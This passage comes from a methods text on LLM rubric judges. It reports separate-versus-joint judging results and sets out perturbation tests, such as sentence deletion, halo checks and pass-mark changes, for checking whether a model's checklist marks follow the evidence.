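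*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares the same two ways of judging on a larger scale. It gave three commercial judge models 5,003 pairs of a submission and a criterion, first one criterion at a time and then with the whole rubric at once. Its main conclusions about accuracy, cost and shared errors were the same in both modes. The criteria could still interfere with one another considerably, because marks can change in both directions and leave average accuracy almost the same. For example, about 13% of Qwen3-14B's HealthBench marks differed between separate and joint judging, but its agreement with GPT-4.1 was 80.1% in one mode and 79.5% in the other.

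An evaluator who needs only a benchmark average may therefore find the cheaper single call good enough. Item order matters more to a student appealing one mark, because that mark may depend on the item's position in the list. Separate calls remove that dependence, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* notes that their cost rises much less than in proportion to the number of requests.

### Testing how the items are filled in

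The experimenter tests the step from X to M by changing the input or the surrounding instructions and having the model fill in the checklist again. Each change should have a predictable effect on particular marks, just as editing the checklist has a predictable effect on the grade. The table lists possible tests for the silicon question.

| Change | What should happen to the marks |
|---|---|
| Delete the sentence saying that the fifth electron feels a core charge of +12 | Item 5 becomes False and the others stay the same |
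| Put the same sentence about reduced repulsion in a strong answer and a weak one | Item 1 is True in both |
| Improve the prose without changing the chemistry | No mark changes |
| Add that another examiner gave the answer a 3 | No mark changes |
| Raise the pass mark from 6 to 7 | No mark changes |
| Ask for the marks without asking for a grade | No mark changes |

Deleting a sentence tests two things. If item 5 stays True, the model didn't base that mark on the evidence it was supposed to use. If item 6 also becomes False, even though the passage about the smaller radius is still there, the loss of one mark has affected another. The experimenter should report how often each error occurs separately, because a model could detect every deletion and still wrongly mark half the other items False.

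Copying the same sentence into a strong answer and a weak one tests more directly for a halo effect. The sentence gives the same evidence for item 1 in both, so the model should mark the item the same way. If the model marks it True more often in strong answers, the rest of the answer is influencing the mark. The sentence has to make sense in both answers, and neither may contain anything else relevant to item 1.

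Varying the pass mark comes closest to testing whether the model fills in items to reach a verdict. Suppose an answer clearly satisfies six items and is borderline on one more. The borderline item determines whether the student passes if the pass mark is 7, but has no effect if it is 6. If the model marks the item True more often when the pass mark is 7, it is judging the item partly by its effect on the verdict. A strict model might do the opposite and mark it True less often. The effect should be largest for answers near the pass mark, and an average over all students could hide it, so the experimenter should look at those answers first.

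The remark about another examiner tests whether a suggested verdict can shift the marks towards it. A model that passes this test may still form its own early verdict. Comparing marks made with and without a request for a grade only partly tests for this, because the model can form an overall impression without being asked.

These comparisons also need a placebo, such as changing the student's identification number. The rubric items should stay in the same order throughout, so that interference between them isn't confused with the effect of the change.

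The tests don't need a complete set of reference marks, because each compares the model's marks before and after a change. But someone has to predict which marks the change should affect, and another language model may be a poor choice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined the most confident errors of Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing an explanation. On these items, 96% of the other judges' verdicts repeated Jev's mistake, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. A second model could therefore approve a wrong prediction for the same reason that the first model would give the wrong mark. For a rubric as short as the silicon checklist, a chemistry teacher could make the predictions instead.
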